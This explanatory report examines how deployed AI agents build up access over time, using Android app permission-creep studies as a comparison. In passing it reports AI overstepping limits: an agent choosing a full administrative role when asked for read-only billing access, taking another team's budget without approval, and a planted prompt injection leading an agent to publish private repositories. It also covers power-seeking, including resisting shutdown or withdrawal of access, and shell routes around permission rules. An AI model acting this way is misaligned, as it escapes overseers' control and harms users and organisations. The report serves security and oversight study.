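# Measuring how deployed AI agents gradually accumulate power: evidence from app permission creep

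## Permissions, agents and what it means to accumulate power

Permission creep happens when a program gains more access over time through a series of small steps. Researchers have studied it for more than a decade in phone apps and browser extensions, which often gained access to more data and functions through updates that users and reviewers missed. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, now gain access in a similar way. Measuring how much access they gain, and what that access lets them do overall, is harder than it seems.

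In a hypothetical case, a small company that organises conferences gives an agent read-only access to its shared mailbox in January. The agent's summaries are good, so in February the office manager lets it send replies. In March, when a conference changes its date, the agent gets permission to edit the company calendar. In May it gets permission to run code so that it can put registrations in a spreadsheet, and in June it gets a payment card with a limit of $500 a month for booking rooms. Someone approved each step for a sensible reason. But by the end of June the agent can read a message from a stranger, write and run a program in response, pay an invoice and send the stranger a confirmation, a combination that nobody approved as a whole.

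Microsoft (2026), in security guidance for companies that deploy agents, describes much the same pattern and calls it common. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, the work expands from finding problems to fixing them, and the team then grants more access than it intended. Microsoft describes this growth as "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited", but does not report how often it happens.

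### How phones and browsers ask for access

A permission is a right to use one kind of data or function, such as reading contacts or sending email. The idea is much older than phones. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) already distinguished permission to read from permission to write. On desktop computers, though, permissions have usually belonged to the user, and any program the user starts runs with all of them. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) gives the example of Solitaire, which needs a window and perhaps a file for saved games, but could also search the player's email.

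Android, Google's phone operating system, instead runs each app under a separate identity and isolates it from other apps' data, so an app must ask for anything outside its own space. The developer starts by listing the permissions the app may use in a file called the manifest. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) reproduces a sample from WhatsApp with lines for the camera, the internet and the state of the phone.

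How Android grants a permission depends on the risk. It grants normal permissions, such as setting the wallpaper, automatically at installation. Android calls permissions dangerous if they guard private data, such as location or the calendar, and these need the user's consent. Google's *Permissions on Android* also describes special permissions, which have their own page in the phone's settings and cover particularly powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps.

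Android changed how users grant permissions in 2015. Up to Android 5.1, users saw the whole list of permissions at installation and had to accept all of them or go without the app, and they could not withdraw a permission later. From Android 6 on, an app has to request dangerous permissions while it is running, ideally when the user reaches the feature that needs them, and the user can refuse or change the answer afterwards. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, first posted in 2019, attributes the change to a realisation that users were not equipped to decide at installation. According to Google's documentation for device makers, permissions an app had received under Android 5 stayed in force after the upgrade until the user revoked them.

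Android also sorts related permissions, such as those for sending and receiving text messages, into permission groups and asks the user once per group. Users see fewer prompts but get less detail, because an app that holds one permission in a group may obtain another without asking again.

Browser extensions, small programs that add functions to a browser, also have a manifest. In Chrome, it includes patterns of web addresses that determine which sites the extension can work on. According to Google's guide for extension developers, Chrome warns the user about some of these requests for access at installation, and developers can leave others until the extension is running.

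### Where an agent's access comes from

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model, called the runtime, gives it the goal and a description of each available tool. The model replies with the name of a tool and the details of the call. The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a limit on steps. The model produces only text, so its tools determine what it can access in the outside world.

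A tool is a program with defined inputs, such as one that searches the web, queries a calendar or runs a command on the computer. Some agents can also install skills, which are packages of instructions that may include further tools. Agents are not limited by a shortage of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, all in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

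Most tools that use an outside service need a credential, a secret that proves the caller's right to use it. The simplest is an API key, which works for whoever holds it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief. Access tokens can be narrower because they carry scopes, which specify the operations and data the token covers. EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference* lists separate Gmail scopes for reading and sending, and the broadest scope also allows permanent deletion. Google advises developers to pick the narrowest scope that meets their needs. Even a narrow scope is imprecise, however. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope for sending mail does not specify the recipient or the task.

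Allow rules are saved settings that let an agent take a class of actions without asking again. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a user who approves a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can choose "Yes, don't ask again". Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says this approval is permanent for that command in that project, whereas approval to edit files lapses when the session ends. A newer version of the documentation says the saved rule covers future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. An allow rule expands what the agent can do unattended by removing a person from the decision, even though it adds no new tool.

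Agents also gain access by delegation. An agent may act for a user with that user's rights, or it may have its own identity and rights. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to establish which of these applies, or how the two are combined. Agents in turn delegate to sub-agents, and a sub-agent that only has to summarise documents can end up with its parent's right to change them.

Budgets of money and compute also belong on the list. A payment card is a budget, and so is a key to a paid model service, which lets the agent buy more computation. Unlike permissions, budgets shrink with use, so what an agent holds today depends on how often someone refills them.

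These permissions are recorded in separate places. In the invented company, the email provider has a record of the mail scopes, a file on a laptop contains the rule about running code, and the bank holds the card limit. A phone app has a manifest that lists its permissions, but an agent generally has no equivalent, so anyone who wants to know its total access must first assemble the list.

### Access granted, reachable, used and needed

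An example in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how much these quantities can differ. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, which stores software projects in repositories, and gives it one token with a broad scope. The access granted is that scope. Reachable access is everything an app or agent could do now with its permissions, credentials and delegated rights, whether or not it does it. Here, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository open to the user. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The task needs two read-only tools on that repository, and the access used is whatever the agent actually calls while doing it.

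Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the access its job requires. Over-privilege is holding more than that at a given moment. Here it covers about 38 tools in the one repository and all 40 in every other. Some of such excess may be stale access, which still works but is no longer needed. The invented agent's right to edit the calendar is stale if nobody has moved a conference since March.

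*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a task requires at the present step from what it will require later, so a permission can be excessive because it was granted too early, even if the task will eventually need it. The paper uses "privilege creep" only for authority that stays reachable after its last justified use, which is close to stale access and narrower than permission creep as defined above. Permission creep can occur without over-privilege when an agent's job grows as fast as its access. An agent that received far too much access on its first day is over-privileged even if its access never grows.

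Of the four quantities, use is often the easiest to observe because services can log it, so it is often used as a proxy for need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that identities across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that judged 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows to be over-privileged. Both figures come from conventional computing rather than AI agents. They suggest that large excess is common, but an unused permission is weak evidence of excess in any single case, since the right to restore a backup may go unused for years and still be necessary. Use can also overstate need, when an agent uses access that its task didn't require.

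### Why a list of permissions is only a proxy for power

The power an agent accumulates is its ability to bring things about with its access and resources. This is separate from its propensity, which is how often it tends to do something when it could.

Computer scientists have long known that a program can have more power than its permissions show. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes the effects it can cause through others. In their example, Bob has no permission to read a file, but Alice does, and she sends him copies. An auditor who checked only Bob's permissions would miss that he can learn everything in the file. To establish what Bob can do, the auditor has to know how Alice behaves. Without that knowledge, the auditor can still use the arrangement of permissions to set an upper bound on Bob's authority,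 which either reliably rules out his access to the file or leaves it as a possibility.

This problem is common with agents that can run code. A Claude Code user can write a rule that lets the web-fetching tool visit a single site, but Anthropic warns that if the agent can also run shell commands freely, it can use an ordinary download program to reach any address. Similarly, a rule against reading a file blocks the built-in tools and the common commands, but it doesn't block a script that opens the file itself unless the user also turns on a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The right to run code counts as one item on the invented company's list, the same as the right to edit the calendar, but it very likely adds more power than all the other items together.

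Combinations of permissions matter as much as single permissions. Microsoft notes that when an agent has access to email, files, a ticketing system and code, each connection may look low-risk on its own. Parkinson and colleagues describe a combination that security researchers call the "lethal trifecta", which consists of private data, content from untrusted sources, and a channel to the outside. They cite a reported case in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The conference company's mailbox held private data and strangers' messages from the start, so the agent had all three elements once it gained the right to send replies in February. This was the first permission added, and it probably looked trivial at the time.

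A list of permissions can also overstate an agent's power. A payment card on an empty account can't buy anything, and a tool that the model can't use competently adds little. Switching to a better model would then increase the agent's power without changing the list. Counts of permissions are still useful evidence, and they are most of the evidence available for phone apps, but it is hard to judge power from a count without knowing which permissions it includes.

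### Levels, rates and sudden jumps

The level is the access an agent holds today, and the rate is additions minus removals per month. The invented agent had one permission in January and five at the end of June. It gained four and lost none in six months, so its level is five and its rate is about 0.7 a month. A second agent that received all five on its first day would have the same level and a rate of zero. It would have had more access than the first agent for most of the half-year, but a study that measured only growth would miss it. The rate also misses changes in the kind of access, since an agent that loses the calendar and gains the payroll scores zero.

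There is some reason to expect positive rates of accumulation. A missing permission gets noticed because the task stops, while a surplus one causes no immediate trouble. Microsoft observes that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found many mechanisms for granting and checking permission but almost none for withdrawing it or letting it expire. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority at all. An agent can therefore keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed. This evidence suggests that removals are likely to be few, but it doesn't measure growth in deployed agents.

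Gradual accumulation also differs from a single sudden escalation, such as an intruder exploiting a software flaw to gain administrator rights. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) contrasts that classical attack with "capability creep", in which an agent builds up access over a series of authorised tool calls until the total exceeds what any one task required. This involves no software flaw, and a system that checks calls one at a time would find no violation.

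*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which an agent oversteps fixed limits during a task through steps that each look reasonable, such as reading records the task does not need or keeping data after the task ends. In permission creep, the limits themselves expand, usually with somebody's approval. Surapani and colleagues describe a case similar to the invented one, in which an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments without any new release of its code. They recommend fresh approval whenever the set of tools changes. An audit that compared actions with current permissions would flag the agent that overstepped but would pass the conference company's agent every month from January to June.

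## Four views of what accumulates and how to measure it

By the end of June the conference company's agent holds five permissions and has passed every audit. People who study agents disagree about whether anything has gone wrong in such a case and, if so, what. Security administrators tend to see permissions that nobody revoked. Some AI safety researchers care less about the permissions than about what the underlying model would do if it had a chance to take more. Companies that make agents often see a manager who reasonably came to trust a useful tool. Others think the list of permissions is the wrong thing to look at, because it leaves out what the agent can do through other agents. These views overlap, and Microsoft's guidance draws on two of them. But each calls for a different measurement, and an agent that looks bad on one can look fine on the others.

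### Access that nobody takes back

Many security administrators see agents as a continuation of the problem of leftover accounts, which they were cleaning up long before agents existed. Access can build up without anyone misbehaving, because a team grants a right to get work moving and nothing later prompts anyone to withdraw it. Microsoft warns that the fastest way to create long-term risk is to give an agent an Owner or Administrator role to unblock a pilot and never revisit it once the workflow runs. If several agents share one secret, withdrawing it is slow and incomplete.

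This view doesn't depend on any theory of models' goals, and it applies equally to highly capable and mediocre models. The remedies are administrative. Microsoft recommends that each agent have its own identity and a named owner, that companies build roles around small units of work, and that extra rights expire when the workflow that required them ends. It also recommends regular reviews to remove stale permissions, and new approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

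This implies comparing the permissions an agent holds with those its job requires. If H is the set it holds and N is the set it needs, the excess is H \ N, the permissions in H but not in N. The prediction is that this excess grows over time. Suppose the conference company now books rooms through an agency and no longer lets anyone move a conference once it has a date. Its agent holds five permissions but needs only three, so the excess is the payment card and the calendar. Yu and colleagues make a similar comparison at every step of a task.

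An auditor can, in principle, read H from records, but has to judge N. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that has to write a report. It can draft the report locally from approved records or send them to an outside analysis service. If it chooses the service, it needs permission to disclose the records, and an audit that compared its access with its plan would find no excess, even though the task didn't require disclosing anything. The auditor therefore has to work out need from the task, including plans the agent didn't choose, which is much harder than reading a log.

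It is also unclear how much leftover access remains because users have no way to withdraw it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents. It found that few of the research systems let users edit or revoke earlier permissions, while most of the commercial agents gave users continuing control. In those commercial products, leftover access would be due more to users not using the controls than to not having them.

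### What a model takes when it could take more

An agent chooses its own actions, so it may take some access that nobody gave it. Counting unreturned grants misses this because it assumes the agent only holds what people give it.

The main reason to expect this is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, give the example of self-preservation, since an agent that no longer exists can't work towards anything. Computing power, money and access are also useful for most purposes. If this idea is right, an agent that reasons well about means and ends is likely to pursue them by default, whatever its owner asked it to do. On this view, the danger differs in kind from leftover permissions. Ordinary grants are limited somewhat by what people will approve, but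 a model that takes access for itself doesn't need approval. It might also undo an administrator's attempt to withdraw that access.

The full argument from power-seeking extends to human disempowerment and existential catastrophe. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the mathematical results that the argument's defenders cite. That dispute matters a great deal for forecasts about advanced AI but less for measurement, because a researcher can count what models take without settling why they take it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use their label for a type of action without attributing it to a particular cause.

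This view implies a controlled test in which the researcher gives a model a task, puts more access within its reach than the task requires, and records what it takes. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measures the gap between the resources an agent acquires and those it needed to succeed. An agent can take resources without any hostile aim. In one of the tasks in *Instrumental Choices*, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can either request an extension or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Moving the credits would serve the user's goal, but the agent would still be taking another team's resources without approval.

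Such tests measure propensity, which alone is a poor guide to how much access a deployed agent has. A model that never takes anything will still end up with a lot of access if its manager agrees to every request. The results are also hard to interpret, since a model may overstep because its instructions were unclear. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the sabotage reported in earlier studies of models resisting shutdown.

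### Trust that grows with use

Managers give new employees more latitude as the employees prove reliable, and this isn't usually considered creep. The same may be true of agents. If an agent does good work, keeping its permissions fixed for months would waste its abilities, so growth in access might be a sign that things are going well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a "steady accumulation of trust" among Claude Code users, who approve more actions automatically as they gain experience.

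Anthropic goes further and claims that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It cites the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, which rose smoothly and nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026. If better models alone had caused the rise, there should have been a jump at each release, so existing models could probably have worked alone for longer than they did. Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

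The overhang is plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish its size. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because five hours is how long the task would take a person and 42 minutes is how long the model ran. METR's test also involved no real consequences, and a 50% success rate is a low standard for letting an agent use a payment card unsupervised. Anthropic also notes that the smooth rise could partly reflect product improvements or more ambitious users. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in concluding that people should trust the agent more.

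The claim also concerns how long agents work unsupervised, which is different from how much they can access. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Feng and colleagues, calls freedom from supervision "autonomy" and breadth of tools "agency", and points out that they vary independently. For example, an unsupervised agent with few tools has high autonomy but low agency. An allow rule raises an agent's autonomy without changing its agency.

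Researchers would measure delegation by recording what users approve and refuse, and how they supervise the agent afterwards. Anthropic argues that effective oversight doesn't require a person to approve every action, as long as someone can step in when it matters. If so, a low number of approvals might be safe.

The main question is whether people's trust in an agent tracks its reliability. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many users approve reflexively. The approval rate alone can't show whether users are acting out of habit, because an attentive user with a reliable agent would also approve nearly everything. To distinguish warranted trust from habit, a study needs to include some requests that users should refuse.

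### Reach beyond the list

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient for agents because it covers only what each identity can access directly. Parisel proposes complementing it with "least autonomy", which also covers the authority that can arise when an agent's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence. Parisel gives two main arguments for least autonomy and illustrates both with an invented enterprise.

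One view is about gatekeeping, the power to approve somebody else's access. In the example, a finance agent can record wire transfers and write entries to a queue of signing authorisations. Another agent can read that queue and the manifest of a software release. Under company policy, an entry in the queue can authorise access to the manifest. The finance agent therefore helps decide whether the other agent can read the manifest. But it has no permission on the manifest itself, so a review of its permissions would not connect it with software releases.

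The other argument, about composition, is that rights that look harmless separately become powerful together. A requesting agent can write a market-risk report, add evidence to a review queue, read decisions, and read a release that needs approval. A deciding agent can read the evidence and the deployment policy, and write the decision. Each agent's rights are sensible for its job, but the requester supplies the evidence the decider uses to grant or refuse the requester's own access. In a simpler case from Wei and Xiong, two agents that are each allowed one purchase will buy two, even if the task called for only one.

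To turn this into a measurement, Parisel draws a graph with an arrow from agent U to agent V if two conditions hold. First, U can write to something V can read, or the two can communicate directly. Second, the permissions involved span a large enough distance in the company's structure. The distance between two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit containing both, counting the whole enterprise as depth 0, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with sensitivity. When the agents are linked through a shared resource, the relevant distance is the largest one between anything U can write and anything V can read. Finance and engineering are both part of operations, which is at depth 1, so a highly sensitive resource in one is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, from a highly sensitive resource in the other. The example uses exactly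 this value as the threshold for drawing an arrow.

An agent's "effective autonomy" is then the set of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. The requester has four actions of its own and the decider has three. An arrow runs from the requester to the decider because the requester writes a finance report and the decider reads an engineering policy, so the requester's effective autonomy contains seven actions. No arrow runs the other way, because everything in that direction lies within one part of finance, at a distance of about 0.014. The decider's effective autonomy therefore stays at three actions. Both agents pass Parisel's separate limit on how widely any single agent's authority may spread, and only the check on the pair flags them.

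An agent's reach can therefore grow when nobody grants it anything. If the company deploys a new agent that reads a queue the requester already writes to, the requester may gain indirect access to the new agent's actions even though its own permissions haven't changed. A monthly comparison of permission lists would miss this. Microsoft likewise recommends that companies analyse permissions in aggregate as well as role by role.

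Effective autonomy is a worst-case measure. Parisel counts everything a second agent can do if the first can reach it, but doesn't claim that the first could command any of it, so the figure will overstate power wherever the second agent checks its inputs well. The distance also ignores the type of operation, so it doesn't distinguish reading a database from deleting it. The company has to supply the organisational tree, the sensitivity labels, the approval rules and the threshold, and lowering the threshold can add arrows but not remove them. Two measurements are therefore comparable only if those inputs stay fixed. Parisel has no data from deployed agents, so the method's false alarm rate is unknown.

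### The argument from apps to agents

None of these views depends on phones. Apps are worth examining because they have a longer record than agents, and an argument from that record to agents might run as follows.

1. Phone apps and browser extensions hold permissions that generally stay in force until somebody withdraws them.
2. Many apps and extensions gained access through small updates, and users and reviewers often missed it.
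3. The causes were ordinary ones: surplus permissions cause no visible trouble, frequent prompts tire people out, and removing leftovers is nobody's job.
4. Agents also hold standing access, and people grant it under similar pressures.
5. So the access of agents will probably also grow in small steps that people miss, unless something about agents blocks those causes.
6. The methods that researchers developed to measure this growth in apps should therefore work for agents, with some changes.

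The first three steps concern apps, and researchers can check much of them against old app versions and user studies. Most of the doubt is about step 4 and what follows from it. Pirch and colleagues support the comparison, arguing that agents need a permission model like those of Android and iOS. They expect it to inherit two familiar problems, approval fatigue and users who grant too much.

*AgentBound* (2025) offers some evidence that Android's permission vocabulary can also describe what AI agents do. It took 16 uses of agents from the research literature, broke each into technical actions, and matched every action to the closest Android permission. Manufacturing, for instance, mapped to internet, Bluetooth and camera. This is encouraging for step 6, but choosing the closest permission would produce a match even where the fit was poor, as with "internet", which covers both checking the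 weather and wiring money.

Some of the problems with reach also have a precedent. Wei and Xiong point out that researchers demonstrated permission re-delegation on Android in 2011. In this failure, an app that lacks a permission gets an app that has it to use it on the first app's behalf.

### Why agents might not behave like apps

An app declares a fixed list of permissions and runs code written in advance, whereas an agent works out what it needs as it goes. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes both older ways of asking for permission unsuitable for agents. Asking at installation works only if someone knows beforehand which resources the program will need, but an agent's behaviour depends on input that arrives while it is running. Asking at run time works on phones because an app uses only a handful of resources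 and the user is already tapping through its screens. An agent booking a flight may need a name, a date of birth, travel dates and a credit card for one request, and asking about each would exhaust the user and defeat the purpose of having an agent.

This is a good argument about how to control agents, but it doesn't show that their access will grow less. If permission prompts are impractical, people may grant more access at once. Wu and colleagues observe that an agent can only use tools and data it knows about, so developers often give it unrestrained access to both. Such an agent's access might not grow at all. That would make step 5 wrong, but it wouldn't be reassuring, because the agent would have had broad access from the start.

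Wu and colleagues also concede that installation-time permissions could still suit some uses, such as managing logins through OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another. These logins can last well beyond a single task, so the comparison with apps may fit best for the kind of access most likely to remain after an agent no longer needs it. They propose an assistant that learns from a user's past decisions about sharing data and makes later ones automatically, which it did with 85.1% accuracy in their tests. If such assistants became common, an agent could gain access without any human approval for a researcher to count.

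Wei and Xiong put the objection more strongly. They write that sixty years of access-control design assumed that code the owner trusts would fix the set of requests, whereas agents "choose what to request". One reply, from *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents (2026)*, is that a task reaches an agent as machine-readable text, so software can compute the necessary permissions when someone assigns the work. This would help more with a well-defined task, such as summarising the issues in one repository, than with an agent that watches a mailbox all year. Even a clear task allows several plans, as in the example of the report.

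Another difference is that agents work across many systems. Android enforces permissions centrally, but *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that servers using the Model Context Protocol each have their own authorisation logic. Some perform no checks, and many check once and save the result. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) adds that these servers are general-purpose intermediaries, so their proper limits are harder to set in advance than those of a phone app with a well-defined use.

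Restrictions also get lost between systems. In an example from Wei and Xiong, a rule to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential that can send mail. An auditor who saw only the credential could not recover the original limit. They also cite a 2026 measurement in which 40.55% of 7,973 live remote servers exposed tools without any authentication. An agent can use such a tool without holding a permission for it, so even a complete list of its credentials would omit some of its access.

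Finally, agents can ask for access or create it. In Anthropic's usage data, when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was to request missing credentials or access 12% of the time. In one incident inside the company, Claude was asked to set up read-only billing access and chose a role with full administrative control, which Anthropic says an automated check caught. A conventional app can also request permissions, but its developer decides on those requests beforehand. An agent may propose a grant itself, get approval from a tired user, and then use the grant to create further access.

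These objections weaken step 6 the most, because researchers who study agents generally have no successive manifests to compare. They weaken step 4 less, since fatigue and neglected clean-up are facts about people and organisations. Apps are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about agents, but growth rates measured in apps are a poor guide to growth rates in agents.

### Five questions that divide the views

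1. **Does access grow?** If the main problem is unreturned access, the number of permissions should rise and seldom fall. If Parisel is right about reach, power can also grow while the number stays constant.
2. **Does anyone notice?** The case for delegation depends on users knowing roughly what they have handed over. If they approve requests without reading them, growth in access is weak evidence of warranted trust.
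3. **How much of the access is excess?** Administrators would subtract what the job needs from what the agent holds, and researchers who study propensity would subtract what a task needs from what the model took. Parisel's method would also count what the agent can do through others. All of these require somebody to decide what counts as necessary or acceptable.
4. **Who or what caused each gain?** A user, an administrator, a software update and the model itself can all add access, and a total doesn't distinguish them. Yet limiting what a model takes will do little if most of the growth comes from managers who say yes.
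5. **Can access be taken back?** For leftover permissions, this may need only a regular review and controls that work. It is harder if a model can acquire the access again, or if the agent keeps a route to the same result through another agent.

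## Did phone apps gain permissions over time?

Some researchers treat the growth of app permissions as more settled than the evidence supports. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025), a study of third-party apps for the video-calling service Zoom, sums up earlier work this way: "Regardless of platform, apps tend to accumulate permissions over time". The three earlier studies it describes all concern Android, and they differ a lot in which apps they followed and what they counted. Their results support a weaker rule, and the trend was downward in at least two quarters.

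### Popular apps from 2009 to 2012

In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, Wei, Gomez and colleagues (2012) searched online archives for old versions of the 50 most popular free apps in each category of Google's app store, which gave them 1,420 apps. They kept the 237 apps that had at least one version in every year from 2009 to 2012, 1,703 versions in total, and recorded which permissions each new version added or dropped.

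Wei and colleagues found 857 permission additions and 183 deletions, or about 4.7 additions per deletion. Two-thirds of the increases included at least one dangerous permission. Android was also defining new permissions in those years, but the researchers traced only 14 of the additions to such platform changes. Facebook's developers added many dangerous permissions early on and later removed many of them, while the messaging app KakaoTalk kept gaining permissions.

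*Who's Watching You Zoom?* reports this result as 90.46% of permission changes being additions, but 857 out of 1,040 is 82%. The higher figure comes from a table in which Wei and colleagues sorted each permission's history into patterns, such as absent at first and present later. It is a share of patterns, not of changes, so the raw counts are safer to use.

### The whole store from 2014 to 2016

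Taylor and Martinovic (2016), in *A Longitudinal Study of App Permission Usage across the Google Play Store*, gave up detail to cover more apps. Every three months, they ran a program that collected the store listing of every app it could find (about 1.6 million). They counted only dangerous permissions and treated a change in an app's version number as an update. This first version of the study covers five snapshots over one year. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, a later version, extends it to seven snapshots over 20 months.

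In the extended version, an average of 13.2% of updated apps added at least one dangerous permission each quarter and 7.9% removed at least one. About four in five updated apps made no change. Among the most downloaded apps, the average number of dangerous permissions rose from 5.1 to 5.5.

These figures give about 1.7 apps adding permissions for every app removing them, compared with 4.7 in the earlier study. The two ratios measure different things, so the difference between them does not mean that creep slowed by nearly two-thirds.

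Wei and colleagues counted each permission added or removed, whereas Taylor and Martinovic counted apps whose total number of permissions changed. An app that gains five permissions in one update adds five to the first count and one to the second. An app that swaps one permission for another adds two to the first count and nothing to the second. Taylor and Martinovic would also miss a permission that was added and then removed between two snapshots.

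The kind of permission also matters. Wei and colleagues included normal permissions, which Android grants automatically, so developers have little reason not to request them. One of the five most frequently added permissions lets an app make the phone vibrate.

The studies also sampled different apps. Wei and colleagues drew theirs from lists of popular free apps, and Taylor and Martinovic found that popular apps and free apps were both more likely to add permissions. In a random sample of 20,000 apps, 18% of those with more than a million downloads had added permissions, compared with 5% of the rest. Among free apps, 4.8% had added permissions, compared with 2.1% of paid apps. The older study may therefore have overstated growth in the store as a whole, even for its own period. To find out whether creep really slowed, someone would have to recount one study's apps in the units the other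 study used.

Very large samples can also contain less independent evidence than they seem to. Taylor and Martinovic found about 17,000 cases in which an app gained a permission and then lost it within the study period. About 7,600 of these involved a single permission, the right to write to the calendar. When they examined apps that had added it, they found that two app-building tools had generated most of them automatically. A default setting in one such tool can therefore look like thousands of separate decisions to ask for more access.

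### How averages hide growth

Developers did not update 86% of apps between one snapshot and the next. Those apps could not ask for new permissions, but they still count in any average across the store. Suppose 100 apps have three dangerous permissions each. In one quarter, developers update 14 of them, and two of the 14 gain a dangerous permission while another loses one. The average rises only from 3.00 to 3.01, although people who use either of the two apps now face a third more dangerous permissions than before. After two years at this pace, the average would be 3.08, a rise of less than 3%, even though apps had gained 16 permissions and lost eight.

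A follow-up study, *To Update or Not to Update* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2017), tracked 380,843 apps that appeared in all eight of its snapshots between October 2014 and September 2016, including apps without updates. In an average quarter, 1.87% of them added dangerous permissions and 1.42% removed some. The 13.2% in Taylor and Martinovic's earlier study is much higher because it covers only the apps that developers updated, about 14% of the store. As a share of the whole store, it is also a little under 2%. The two percentages describe nearly the same behaviour, and quoting either without its denominator can make permission creep look common or rare.

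We can't infer much from either figure about the apps people use most, because developers update those more often. Taylor and Martinovic detected four or more updates over two years in 45% of the most popular apps, but in only 5% of randomly chosen ones. If each quarter with an update carried an independent 13.2% chance of a new dangerous permission, an app with updates in four quarters would have a 43% chance of gaining at least one. A small quarterly rate can therefore add up to a substantial chance over the life of an app. The true figure is probably lower than 43%, since some apps add permissions repeatedly and others never do. Calciati and colleagues note that the vast majority of apps keep the same permission list across many releases.

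This also complicates the finding that popular apps are more likely to add permissions. Because the test compared apps rather than updates, it doesn't distinguish between developers of popular apps asking for more at each update and asking at the usual rate but publishing more updates. The difference would matter for agents, because the owner of an agent that works every day has far more occasions to approve something than the owner of one that runs once a quarter. A company that averaged over all its agents could miss rapid growth in permissions among the few it uses most.

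### The apps that last long enough to count

Researchers who follow the same apps over time have to leave out those that disappear. Wei and colleagues dropped 83% of the apps in their initial sample because they lacked a version from at least one year. Developers had probably abandoned some of these apps, and an abandoned app gains no permissions. Excluding them would make permission growth look more common than it was.

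The direction of the bias is less clear in the 2017 study. Its panel covers about a fifth of the 1.9 million apps available at the end of the period. It excludes apps that left the store, so it would understate growth if Google or the developers tended to withdraw the most intrusive ones. It also excludes every app added after October 2014.

Researchers can avoid this selection by averaging over all apps in the store at each date, but the average then also changes as apps enter and leave the store. Taylor and Martinovic's 2016 work shows that the choice of method can change which apps appear to gain the most permissions. In the first version, apps with up to 1,000 downloads rose from an average of 2.5 permissions to 2.9, while those with more than a million stayed at about 4.6. In the extended version, which followed apps present in every snapshot, popular apps gained the most permissions.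 A figure caption in the extended version says that less downloaded apps had the greater increase, but this contradicts the text and looks like a leftover from the first version.

The 2017 data support the text. Among apps present throughout, average permissions rose by 0.96% for those with up to 1,000 downloads, 3.38% for the middle group and 5.29% for those with more than a million. The first version's result could still be right for the store as a whole. If new, little-known apps arrived with more permissions than their predecessors, the average for small apps would rise without any app gaining permissions, so the rise would not be permission creep.

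The studies agree more on the direction of change than on the number of permissions. The 2017 study found that the average for apps with more than a million downloads rose from 3.40 to 3.58, while the 2016 study reported a rise from 5.1 to 5.5, although the periods they cover overlap almost completely. The increase is small in both studies.

### Permissions declared and permissions used

These counts cover the permissions that apps declare, and an app may declare a permission its code never uses. Wei and colleagues checked for this with Stowaway, a tool that compares an app's declared permissions with the Android functions its code calls. They call an app over-privileged if it has a permission it never uses. This definition misses some apps that have more access than their job requires. For example, a torch app that reads its user's contacts would not count as over-privileged for having that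 permission.

By this measure, 19.6% of the apps became over-privileged, 25.2% were over-privileged from the start and stayed so, and 11.6% improved. If these shares compare first and last versions, the over-privileged proportion rose from 36.8% to 44.8%. This deterioration is fairly modest compared with the 4.7 permissions added for every one removed, presumably because the apps used many of the new permissions.

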